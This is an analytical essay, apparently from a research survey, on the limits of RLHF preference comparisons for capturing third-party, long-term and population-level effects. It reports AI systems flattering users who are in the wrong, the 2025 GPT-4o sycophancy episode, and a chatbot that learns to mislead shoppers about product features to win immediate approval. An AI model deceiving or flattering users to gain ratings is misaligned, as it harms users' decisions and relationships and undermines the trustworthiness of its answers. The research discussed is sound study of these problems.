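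## Do comparisons register effects on third parties and on physical surroundings?

The neighbour with the drums doesn't read or vote on the two responses, so a comparison can reflect the neighbour's interests only through a rater, who reads both as the user or in the user's place. In Chatbot Arena, the raters are the users themselves. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers were asked to pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026).

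### What the rater can see

Suppose a third response, C, told the user how to get into the neighbour's garage and slash the drum skins. Raters comparing A and C could see the harm to the neighbour, and their choice would show something about how much they mind it. Preference datasets contain many pairs like this, because some users ask for dangerous or illegal things and models sometimes comply and sometimes refuse. Raters don't always favour the potential victim, as the conflicting preferences about refusals in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena show.

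A and B show no such effects, though A's finished letter may make a complaint more likely. If the reward model gives a letter a weight of 0.9, as in the earlier example, every response with a letter gets that bonus and carries whatever risk the letter brings.

A rater who has lived through a feud might foresee the complaint and vote for B. If many raters did so, the weight on letters would fall. That would protect the neighbour a little, but it could also penalise letters to landlords and insurers unless the reward model learned to distinguish the situations.

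### Justice, politics and animals in preference data

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, audited HH-RLHF for the human values at stake in its conversations. They drew up seven categories from papers in nine journals, mostly in philosophy, and five researchers labelled 6,501 items by hand. About 68% of the items concerned getting practical information or gaining knowledge. The smallest category, justice and human and animal rights, had 203 items (3.1%). Across all HH-RLHF conversations, a classifier trained on these labels put 1.76% of the chosen versions and 1.76% of the rejected versions in that category.

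These topics are clearly rare, but the audit provides less evidence about differences within pairs. Each item has a single label covering both the user's message and the reply. In one item, a user asks why they can't hit their own dog, and the assistant answers that hurting dogs is illegal. The question already raises the dog's interests, so a callous reply might have received the same label. As with refusals in HH-RLHF, equal overall rates don't show how many pairs differ, and the share could be as high as about 3.5%. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens. Since the two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation are identical up to the last reply, it may have labelled the same text twice in long conversations.

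An audit of this kind would also miss the effect on the neighbour. It would probably classify the question about the drums as a request for practical information, since the user doesn't present it as a matter of justice.

Civic issues are easier to find because people ask about them directly. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used GPT-4o to classify responses on topics such as immigration, abortion and climate change as supportive, neutral or opposed. In standard preference datasets, the chosen and rejected responses had nearly identical distributions of stances. Such data provide little training signal for changing a model's stance, whether or not the two responses in a pair often differ in stance.

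Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training rarely changes the values a model acquired in supervised fine-tuning. Their results for UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, are more mixed. On climate change, the average probability of a supportive stance rose by only 1 percentage point with DPO, but by 20 with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and 27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Some of these changes may come from the algorithm or from other features that happen to accompany a stance.

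Animals depend on human raters even more than neighbours do. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) points out that animals can't answer questionnaires, and argues that annotators recruited without restrictions will bring a common-sense morality that favours humans. It suggests interviewing people who reject that view or employing them as annotators. But those annotators could express their view only when comparing responses that differ in how animals are treated.

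When an assistant can act, reading its responses may not be enough to judge the effects of its actions. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) notes that earlier animal-welfare benchmarks score text answers and don't measure whether a model's concern carries over into its tool use. If an assistant has booked a tourist a seat at a bullfight, a rater might compare two confirmation messages that differ in layout and friendliness, even though the effect on the bull is the same in both cases.

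### What flattering advice does to a quarrel

Researchers have measured some of what happens after users read advice about personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied replies that affirm the user's actions even when the user is in the wrong. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed the posters' actions in 51% of cases on average.

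Three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States then tested the effect on people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants who got the affirming version felt more strongly that they were right and were less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. Willingness to repair the relationship was 28% and 21% lower in the two experiments with imagined disputes and 10% lower in the one with real conflicts, where the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale.

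The participants nevertheless rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. A reward model trained on such judgements would learn to favour advice that makes reconciliation less likely. Unlike an attribute held constant, the effect on the absent person varies between these replies, and raters prefer the ones that are worse for that person.

In an exploratory analysis, the affirming replies were also less likely to mention or consider the other person's perspective. So a difference that raters could see in the text accompanied a difference in what happened afterwards, unlike in the example of a kind opening sentence followed by the same letter. But Cheng and colleagues didn't vary consideration for the other person on its own, so we don't know whether adding a sentence about the neighbour's side would help.

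The experiments mainly measured stated intentions, and nobody followed up to see whether participants made peace. Their letters to the other person provide some evidence, since 75% contained an apology or admission of fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after affirming ones. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from people reacting to disapproval.

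More importantly for preference data, each participant saw only one kind of reply. Someone who sees both side by side might find the flattery more obvious, or might like it even more by contrast. The ratings are some evidence of which reply people would choose in a comparison, but the votes in existing datasets are more direct evidence.

### Do raters reward taking the user's side?

To examine those votes, Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled conversations from three datasets, kept those in which the user made a claim, and had a language model score each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. Moral and interpersonal claims are the closest match to a quarrel with a neighbour. The grader counted a claim as contested if there was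 a serious case on both sides, and invalid if it was refuted.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with equally agreeable responses | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters preferred agreement on average, but often when it was deserved. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena voters also clearly favoured validation when the user's moral claim was wrong, while Community Alignment raters slightly disfavoured it. Some of these categories may have few examples, since the minimum was just over 100, so small gaps could be noise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite an analysis by Cheng's group that found slightly more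 social sycophancy in preferred responses across four datasets.

Depending on the dataset, between 40% and 70% of pairs showed no difference in agreeableness on this scale. Those pairs can't train a model to flatter the user more or less. Agreeableness is also only a rough proxy for how a response treats the other person. For example, a response can agree that the drumming is too loud and still suggest asking the neighbour about different hours.

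Preference training may not be the main source of this behaviour. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. On a benchmark of personal advice and social dilemmas, the base models' sycophancy scores ranged from 41% to 53%. After supervised fine-tuning they ranged from 75% to 84%, and after preference training from 74% to 88%. Across this and two other benchmarks, preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

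These results weaken the claim that raters taught the models to flatter users. They also show that preference training on these datasets didn't remove a habit the models already had, as one would expect if many pairs contain no relevant difference and the rest give a weak or mixed signal. Raters' preferences could still have influenced the models indirectly, because fine-tuning examples often come from older chat models that had gone through preference training.

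### When responses did differ in sustainability

Environmental harm falls mostly on people outside the conversation. Movva and colleagues found that 13% of response pairs in Community Alignment differed in how much they emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options. With length held fixed, responses that emphasised these won 34 percentage points less often, one of the strongest preferences they reported for the dataset.

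The raters may have cared about the environment and still rejected responses about sustainability. 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and when Movva and colleagues read the examples, sustainability seemed irrelevant to what the users had asked. A single model wrote most of these candidates under an instruction to express diverse values, so someone who asks for a cheap weekend away might get one list of bargains and another of eco-lodges, and choose the bargains because they answer the question.

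The estimate is also correlational. Responses that emphasise sustainability may also recommend more expensive options, sound preachier or be less specific, and the regression controls only for length. A causal test would compare two answers with the same options, prices and tone, only one of which includes environmental information. It would also need prompts where that information matters, such as a question about which heating system to install.

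The votes show what these raters liked to read in reply to these prompts, but not how they would weigh pollution against convenience if they could see the consequences, and they include no judgement from the people the pollution would affect. But Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model might also apply the penalty to prompts where sustainability is relevant. In that case, varying the attribute would have done more harm than holding it constant, at least for a reward model that would otherwise have given it no weight.

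### The vase that nobody broke

Comparisons of physical behaviour have the same gap. Suppose a person compares two clips of a household robot crossing a room to a purple door. In one clip the robot goes straight there, and in the other it wanders first. It breaks no vases in either clip, so the weight on broken vases cancels out of the comparison, and the robot learns only to be quick. If someone later puts a vase on the shortest path, a reward with no weight on broken vases gives the robot no reason to walk around it.

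Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, proposed learning such preferences from the state of a room that people have been using. In their example, Alice sends a robot to the door and forgets to mention a vase. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, considers every way Alice could have produced the state s₀ that the robot finds:

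p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over all histories τ that end in s₀

Here θ contains the weights that Alice gives to features of the room, such as broken vases. The formula assumes that she usually acts in line with those weights. The algorithm finds the θ that makes the observed state most likely, then adds it to the reward for the task the robot was given.

For instance, suppose Alice has crossed the room three times and the vase is still intact, and that a person who didn't care about the vase would knock it over on half of all crossings. The vase would survive all three crossings with probability 1/8 if she didn't care and about 1 if she did. If both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that she cares is 8/9, or about 89%. Two clips without a broken vase don't provide this evidence, because the person comparing them did nothing to keep it intact.

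*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the state of the environment as an implicit human choice. In its example, a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. The carpet is pristine, so people must have avoided walking on it, and the robot should too. This inference works only if carpets show footprints. In Alice's room, the final state would look the same whether or not she had walked on the carpets, so it is little evidence of how she feels about them.

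Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated environments. The robot went around the vase, avoided stepping on a moving toy train, and harvested apples without being told to, because some were already in a basket. In another test, one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and also that she didn't want batteries, because the two preferences explain the state almost equally well. This is the problem of attributes that vary only together, but the robot still did the right thing and put the remaining battery in the train.

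The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. That vase would be intact whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm gave it a weight close to zero and the robot walked through it. Two simpler methods, which penalise changes to the room or the loss of future options, protected the distant vase. But with these methods the robot also left the apples on the trees, because they could not distinguish changes Alice wanted from other changes.

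The method requires a model of how the environment works and a handwritten list of features. If "broken vases" isn't on the list, the robot can't learn anything about vases from seeing one intact. In these tests, the method was also given Alice's starting point. When the starting point is uncertain, the method has to account for more histories, including some in which she could have broken the distant vase. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) adapts the idea to deep learning by sampling possible histories backwards from the observed state, but it cautions that the state can't completely replace other information about the reward.

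A chat assistant sees only the part of the world that the user describes, but even that can help it infer what the user wants to preserve. If the user mentions that they and the drummer have taken in each other's parcels for six years, they probably want to keep the friendship, which is a little like the intact vase. The inference is less useful for people whose interests the user has never considered. The state of the world reflects the preferences of those who had the power to shape it, so an assistant might infer from a polluted river that nobody minds the pollution, when the people who mind couldn't stop it.

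## Can a comparison made in one session teach anything about a user's long-term good?

Users usually vote on a response within minutes of getting it, but some of the effects they would care about take months to develop. Someone who lets a chatbot write every awkward message may be glad of the help each time, then find a year later that they struggle to write one alone. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) uses the term "alignment myopia" for training that relies on immediate preferences and neglects such later harms.

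### A missing signal and a wrong one

Suppose the user with the noisy neighbour wants to send the neighbour a message. Response D writes the message and offers to write any later ones. Response E asks what the user wants to say and helps them put it in their own words. Nobody knows at the time of the vote how the user will cope with awkward messages a year later, so that outcome is missing from the data for both responses.

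If both responses in every pair take over the writing, as D does, this attribute cancels out of the comparison, and the reward model may inherit a leaning from its base model.

If raters are shown D and E as a pair, many will choose D because it saves them work. Suppose taking over the writing is worth 0.8 to raters on the day, and the later loss of skill would be worth −1.5 if they could take it into account. A weight that included both would be −0.7, but only the 0.8 can be estimated from the data. With β = 1 and two responses that were equally likely at first, the ideal trained policy becomes about 2.2 times as likely to write D as E. With a weight of −0.7, it would be about half as likely to write D as E.

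The estimate of 0.8 correctly describes what raters liked, and collecting more votes of the same kind will only make it more precise. A developer can fix a missing signal by adding pairs that differ in the attribute, but fixing a wrong signal requires giving raters some information about the later outcome. The affirming replies in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which made people less willing to repair a quarrel, are an example of a wrong signal.

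### What Claude's users approved of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. But in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

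Disempowerment in this sense differs from dependence. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if people need that skill to see their situation accurately or to act on their values. Sharma and colleagues rated reliance on the assistant separately and found that disempowerment potential was more common where reliance was stronger.

They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of potential, the flagged conversations were more likely than average to have a thumbs-up. This suggests a wrong signal, but the ratings are not comparisons. They apply to whole conversations, they come only from users who chose to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Users may also have liked something else about these conversations, such as getting a definite answer.

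Approval was well below average in conversations with signs that harm had already affected users' actions or moral judgements. Some users, for example, sent a message that Claude had drafted, then returned to say that they regretted it and that "it wasn't me". The low approval is partly built into the measure, because expressions of regret were among the signs of harm. But where users had adopted a false belief, approval stayed above average, presumably because they still held it. Later feedback can therefore correct the signal only if people recognise what went wrong.

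### Does choosing by score change how often disempowering answers win?

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, Anthropic's name for a reward model. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, such as when the user asked to be told what to do, and the team kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 responses to each conversation, and Opus 4.5 graded whether each response supported disempowerment.

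The team used best-of-n sampling to see which responses the preference model would select. As n increased, the rate of disempowering responses did not change substantially. For comparison, they added two artificial selectors: one always picked a disempowering response when available, and the other always avoided them.

This comes closest to a direct test of indifference. The candidates included both kinds of response, the score alone decided which one won, and choosing among 32 would magnify a modest leaning. Suppose half the candidates are disempowering and score half a standard deviation higher on average. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a disempowering response would win about 75% of the time with 32 candidates. A flat rate is therefore some evidence against a strong general leaning.

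The model may still score one kind of response higher in individual conversations, since differences in opposite directions could cancel out in the average. Sharma and colleagues print four pairs in which the disempowering response scored higher, by 0.4 to 1.0 points. In one of them, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten asks the assistant to decide what they should do first. Both responses tell the user to eat, but the lower-scoring one adds that the user knows their own situation better and ends by asking what sounds more doable.

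That example also shows why the grades are uncertain. Sharma and colleagues call their grader noisy. It sometimes gave different grades to responses with no apparent difference, and sometimes graded identical advice differently only because one version added a phrase such as "you know best". They caution that the true effect may be smaller than the measured one. But random errors could also hide a leaning. If the grader mislabelled 20% of responses at random, a true rise from 50% to 75% would look like a rise from 50% to 65%. The two artificial selectors can't be used to check the grades, because they used the same grades that measured their success and would have looked perfect even if the labels were random.

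The result also doesn't show why the preference model had no strong leaning. Its training pairs may have contained little information about disempowerment, or users' preference for decisive answers may have offset other examples that penalised such answers.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

A randomised trial can measure both the immediate appeal of a trait and its later effects. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports such a trial with 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom. The researchers varied how much a Llama model sought a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing emotions or claiming to have had its own experiences. They used a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations at an adjustable strength. Each participant talked to one of five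 versions, from cold and formal to very warm, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly between the two. Relationship-seeking versions also left people in a better mood just after a conversation, by 2.53 points on average, but this benefit faded over the sessions.

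After the month, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The estimates were 0.00 and 0.04 standard deviations, and the confidence intervals included effects no larger than about 0.1 in either direction. That is fairly strong evidence against a large average effect within a month, but it doesn't exclude slower effects or serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

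Attachment did increase among people given a relationship-seeking version. They were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and almost 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern.

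Preference data collected in the first session would therefore have overstated the lasting appeal of warmth, but they would have been right about its direction, since the warmer versions were still more appealing after a month. Whether the weight on warmth is wrong for the user's long-term good depends on how one values attachment that brings no measurable health benefit. Moderately warm versions were the most engaging and produced the most attachment, so a single weight on warmth would misrepresent even what people liked.

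### From short-term votes to trained models

PRISM-X tested what a model learns from such votes. Kirk and colleagues invited people back two years after they had rated responses for PRISM, and 530 took part. Each talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. Two were versions of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the PRISM ratings, one of them personalised to each participant. People ranked the fine-tuned versions first more often than the original.

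A language model graded the conversations for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning had raised sycophancy by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking by 0.63 and specificity (concrete, tailored content) by 0.46. With length and the other traits held fixed, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, compared with 1.11 for relationship-seeking and 4.88 for specificity.

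Multiplying the two sets of numbers gives a rough estimate of each trait's contribution, about 2.2 points for specificity and about 1.8 for sycophancy and relationship-seeking together. The fine-tuned models were ahead by 4 to 6 points overall, so users were not merely rewarding flattery. But these estimates are correlational, and PRISM-X didn't measure whether anyone was better or worse off later, because the session took less than an hour on average. The results of Yang and colleagues also suggest that preference training may not be the largest source of sycophancy.

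In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

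A small change in the balance between two rewards can turn a penalty for flattery into a reward. Suppose the primary reward takes 0.6 points off a flattering answer and the ratings add 1.0. If the developer multiplies the ratings by 0.5, flattery lowers the total by 0.1 points, but with a multiplier of 0.7, flattery raises it by 0.1.

The tests before release had the same weakness as the training signal. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the update. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Since OpenAI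 had changed several things at once, we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

### Trials that lasted for weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, measured people's choices within a session and what happened over the following weeks. They compared a chatbot that affirmed the user's views, a neutral one that presented several perspectives and one that challenged the user. In one experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three and chose which they would most like to continue with. The affirming chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, against 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to report that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

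Another experiment randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. By the end, people with the affirming chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The time people spent with others didn't change significantly.

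Together these experiments are the clearest case of a wrong signal, because most people chose a trait that made a later outcome worse. But the effect was small and self-reported, and the people who made the choice were a different group from those the team followed for three weeks. The affirming chatbot may suit some of the people who choose it. Its users also felt better after conversations and found them more helpful, so whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends on how much weight one gives each effect.

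Learning may be another example. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 61% of participants with access to AI reported using it mainly to get answers directly. In a later test, they solved fewer problems and skipped more than participants who had used the AI in other ways, although the groups had been level on the first test. Participants chose how to use the AI, so differences in motivation that the first test missed might explain part of the result.

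*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items per minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Again, weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. But people were also faster with AI than they later were without it, so their speed with help overstated their skill. A student comparing a full solution with a hint can judge only how well they do with help, not how well they will do later without it. Neither experiment asked participants to choose between a full solution and a hint, so the experiments provide evidence of worse later performance but not of which response people would prefer.

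The evidence on emotional dependence is mixed. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) studied 89 people who used a chatbot for social and emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day. After five weeks they reported more attachment and satisfaction, but no measurable increase in dependency. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service with chatbot characters, twice about a year apart. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey. Participants also weren't assigned to use the service, so other changes in their lives could explain both their use and their lower well-being.

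Asking people again after a month might not give an unbiased judgement. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a 28-day randomised trial with ChatGPT, reports that emotional support from AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. If use changes what people want, their later answers partly reflect the effect that they are being asked to judge.

### Showing raters what happened next

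Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing raters a likely outcome before they vote. Their main example is a shop where a customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table of every product's features, but the customer has to ask. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows:

1. The chatbot produces two alternative conversations with the same customer.
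2. A language model plays the customer and decides after each conversation whether to buy one of three products or nothing.
3. A world model, here also a language model, reveals what the customer would find out afterwards, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. A judge, again a language model, compares the two conversations in the light of these outcomes.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on the resulting preference pairs in the usual way, with a reward model or with DPO.

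With ordinary feedback, step 3 is missing and the judge has to predict the outcome. Let s be the true state of the world, z the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s) how good the outcome is. The two kinds of feedback then estimate

foresight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from the customer's beliefs b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of U(s), with s drawn from the world model P(s)

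The chatbot influences z, so it can raise the foresight value by misleading the customer. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution, and that U is 1 for a suitable purchase at the lowest price, −1 for an unsuitable one and 0 for none. If the chatbot falsely claims that one model has 8K and the customer is 90% convinced, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and the value is 0, so immediate feedback favours the lie. In hindsight, the lie has a value of −1 and the truth still has a value of 0. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model removes the incentive to mislead, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

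They trained models on 10,000 pairs for each of three tasks: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on courses. With immediate feedback, simulated satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. With hindsight, both rose. They then tested two versions of a shopping assistant, trained with DPO, on 200 people, each of whom used one version:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
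|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with the two assistants right after the conversation, so a rating collected then would barely have distinguished them, even though one led to far worse decisions.

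It is less clear that the method would work for dependence or loss of skill. In the shop, the simulated outcome comes from a table of facts, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. No such table shows what a year of ready-made messages does to a person. A language model would have to predict the effect without one, and if it wrongly predicted no harm from D, the judge would still favour D.

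Dependence also undermines the argument about independent errors. The world model in the shop doesn't need the conversation as input, because the conversation affects the outcome only through what the customer buys. If the outcome is a change in the user, the simulator needs the conversation to predict it. A chatbot could then learn to write responses that lead the simulator to predict a happy future, just as it learned to mislead the customer. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complex causal chains will need other forms of simulation.

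Measuring real outcomes would avoid the guesswork, but it takes time. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation, detects a related event such as a booking confirmation, and then asks whether they would change their rating. In a two-week trial, eight participants gave 71 follow-ups. When they changed their rating of trust in the answer, they mostly lowered it, often after checking other sources. The trial was tiny, and the extension can't establish whether the chatbot's advice caused the event. A gradual loss of confidence also has no distinct event, like a booking, that could trigger the follow-up question.

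### Could better-informed raters vote for the long term?

Raters don't need to wait a year if they can recognise responses that tend to cause trouble. A rater who knows about the risk can see D's offer to write every future message and vote for E. Signs of dependence also appear in what users write. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) identified such signs in conversations with companion chatbots. One participant was sad to be venting to an AI because they felt they had no one else. In *Who's in Charge?*, Claude Opus 4.5 rated the severity of such patterns within one level of human ratings in over 95% of cases, so a language model could apply detailed guidelines at scale.

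After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. It has also looked for signs of emotional attachment in ChatGPT conversations. Sharma and colleagues published their classification prompts, which others could adapt as instructions for raters. Such instructions would change the preference pairs, whereas a release test can stop a flattering model but leaves the pairs unchanged.

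Even an informed rater is only predicting what will help the user in the long term, and the accuracy of that prediction is limited by what the rater knows. *Who's in Charge?* includes a pair of responses to a divorcing father whose daughter is crying in her room and who asks what to do that night. The response graded as disempowering gives him direct instructions, then urges him to find a therapist for himself and his daughter. The other gives similar advice but stresses that he knows his daughter best and asks what feels truer to him. A rater following the grader's rules would choose the second, yet the first might do more to reduce his reliance on a chatbot. Only a trial that followed people like him could show which response is better.

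Some signs also appear only across sessions. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, contrast one mention of depressive thoughts with a trend over many conversations. A rater who sees only today's conversation can't tell whether this is the user's first request for a message or their fiftieth, although D may be harmless the first time and a bad idea by the fiftieth.

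The most worrying cases are also rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.03% of ChatGPT messages indicate potentially heightened emotional attachment. A random sample of 100,000 prompts would include about 30 such messages. Even if each pair of responses differed in the relevant attribute and every rater knew what to look for, the weight specific to these cases would have a standard error of at least 0.37. Developers would have to seek out such conversations to estimate it more precisely.

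## Can comparing two responses reveal effects that arise only across a population?

One formal complaint about the drums gives the council's noise office a little work. But if a million users with noisy neighbours get response A, with its ready-made letter, the office may build up such a backlog that it stops answering anyone. The backlog depends on how many people get that advice, so it isn't a property of any single response. Other effects of this kind include a narrowing of the opinions and ideas in circulation, and a mistake that many people make at once because they asked the same model.

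Preference pairs carry little information about effects that arise only across a population. A single response changes the population too little for a rater to notice, and some population effects can't be written as a sum of the effects of single responses.

### One answer among a million

Suppose N people ask the same question, and pᵢ is the share of them who get answer i. A simple measure of variety is the chance that two randomly chosen people got different answers:

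D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

If one person gets a different answer, D changes by at most about 2/N. With a million people, that is 0.000002.

Suppose also that raters value variety so much that they would rate a world where everyone gets a different answer 5 points higher than one where everyone gets the same answer. One response then adds at most 0.00001 points. Even if raters could perceive such a difference, detecting it would take about 160 billion pairs, given the best-case standard error of 2/√n.

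The effect on each person is tiny, but the total may not be. If one extra letter delays a million other cases by a second each, it adds more than eleven days of waiting. A rater who knew that figure could weigh it against the letter's usefulness. The 1/N argument therefore depends on what raters can see, and better information could overcome it in some cases.

Raters could also imagine that everyone will get the response they choose. This would help in the noise office example, since a million letters are clearly worse for the office than a million suggestions to knock on the drummer's door. It wouldn't help with variety, because D is 0 whether everyone gets A or everyone gets B, so the attribute is constant again.

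### Two slogans

The second argument holds even for a rater with perfect information. Suppose bakers keep asking a model for a slogan, and the reward model gives slogans A and B a score of 2 each. The average score of a policy is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y)

which is linear in the policy's probabilities.

| Policy | Average score | Variety D |
|---|---|---|
| Always slogan A | 2 | 0 |
| Always slogan B | 2 | 0 |
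| Each slogan half the time | 2 | 0.5 |

A developer cannot add a fixed score s(y) for single responses whose average equals the diversity D under every policy, whatever instructions the raters had and however many pairs they judged. The first row would require s(A) = 0 and the second would require s(B) = 0. The average under the third policy would then also be 0, but D is 0.5.

Shared errors work the same way. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of getting a tax question wrong, and a million people ask it. If the errors are independent, very close to 20,000 people get a wrong answer. If everyone gets the same answer, there is a 2% chance that all million are wrong. The expected number of wrong answers is 20,000 in both cases, so the average score is the same, but a tax office would much prefer the first.

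Even a small difference in score breaks an exact tie between the slogans. If A scores 2.00 and B scores 1.99, the policy with the highest average score always writes A. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a similar example with two responses that people like almost equally. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) had already observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising the score alone unavoidably collapses a language model's distribution.

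Training can favour one slogan even when the scores are exactly equal. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an idealised learner and derived

rate of change of log(p_A / p_B) = p_A·a_A − p_B·a_B

Here p is a response's current probability, and a is its advantage, meaning its score minus the policy's average score. Suppose the policy writes A 50% of the time, B 40%, and a bad slogan that scores 0 10% of the time. Both good slogans have the same positive advantage, but A's is multiplied by 0.5 and B's by 0.4, so A's lead grows. Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, but in this example it would be slow because both advantages shrink as the bad slogan disappears. Without a bad slogan, there would be no drift.

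### What the KL penalty adds

The KL penalty isn't linear in the policy's probabilities, so it can reward variety. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) splits it into two parts:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y|x)]

The first part is the policy's entropy H, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The second favours responses that the reference model already produces often.

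When A and B score equally, the two parts together preserve the reference model's proportions. If that model writes A nine times as often as B, so does the ideal trained policy. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves this for equally rewarded answers and concludes that the penalty can preserve diversity among them but never improve it, so it won't restore variety that the reference model has already lost.

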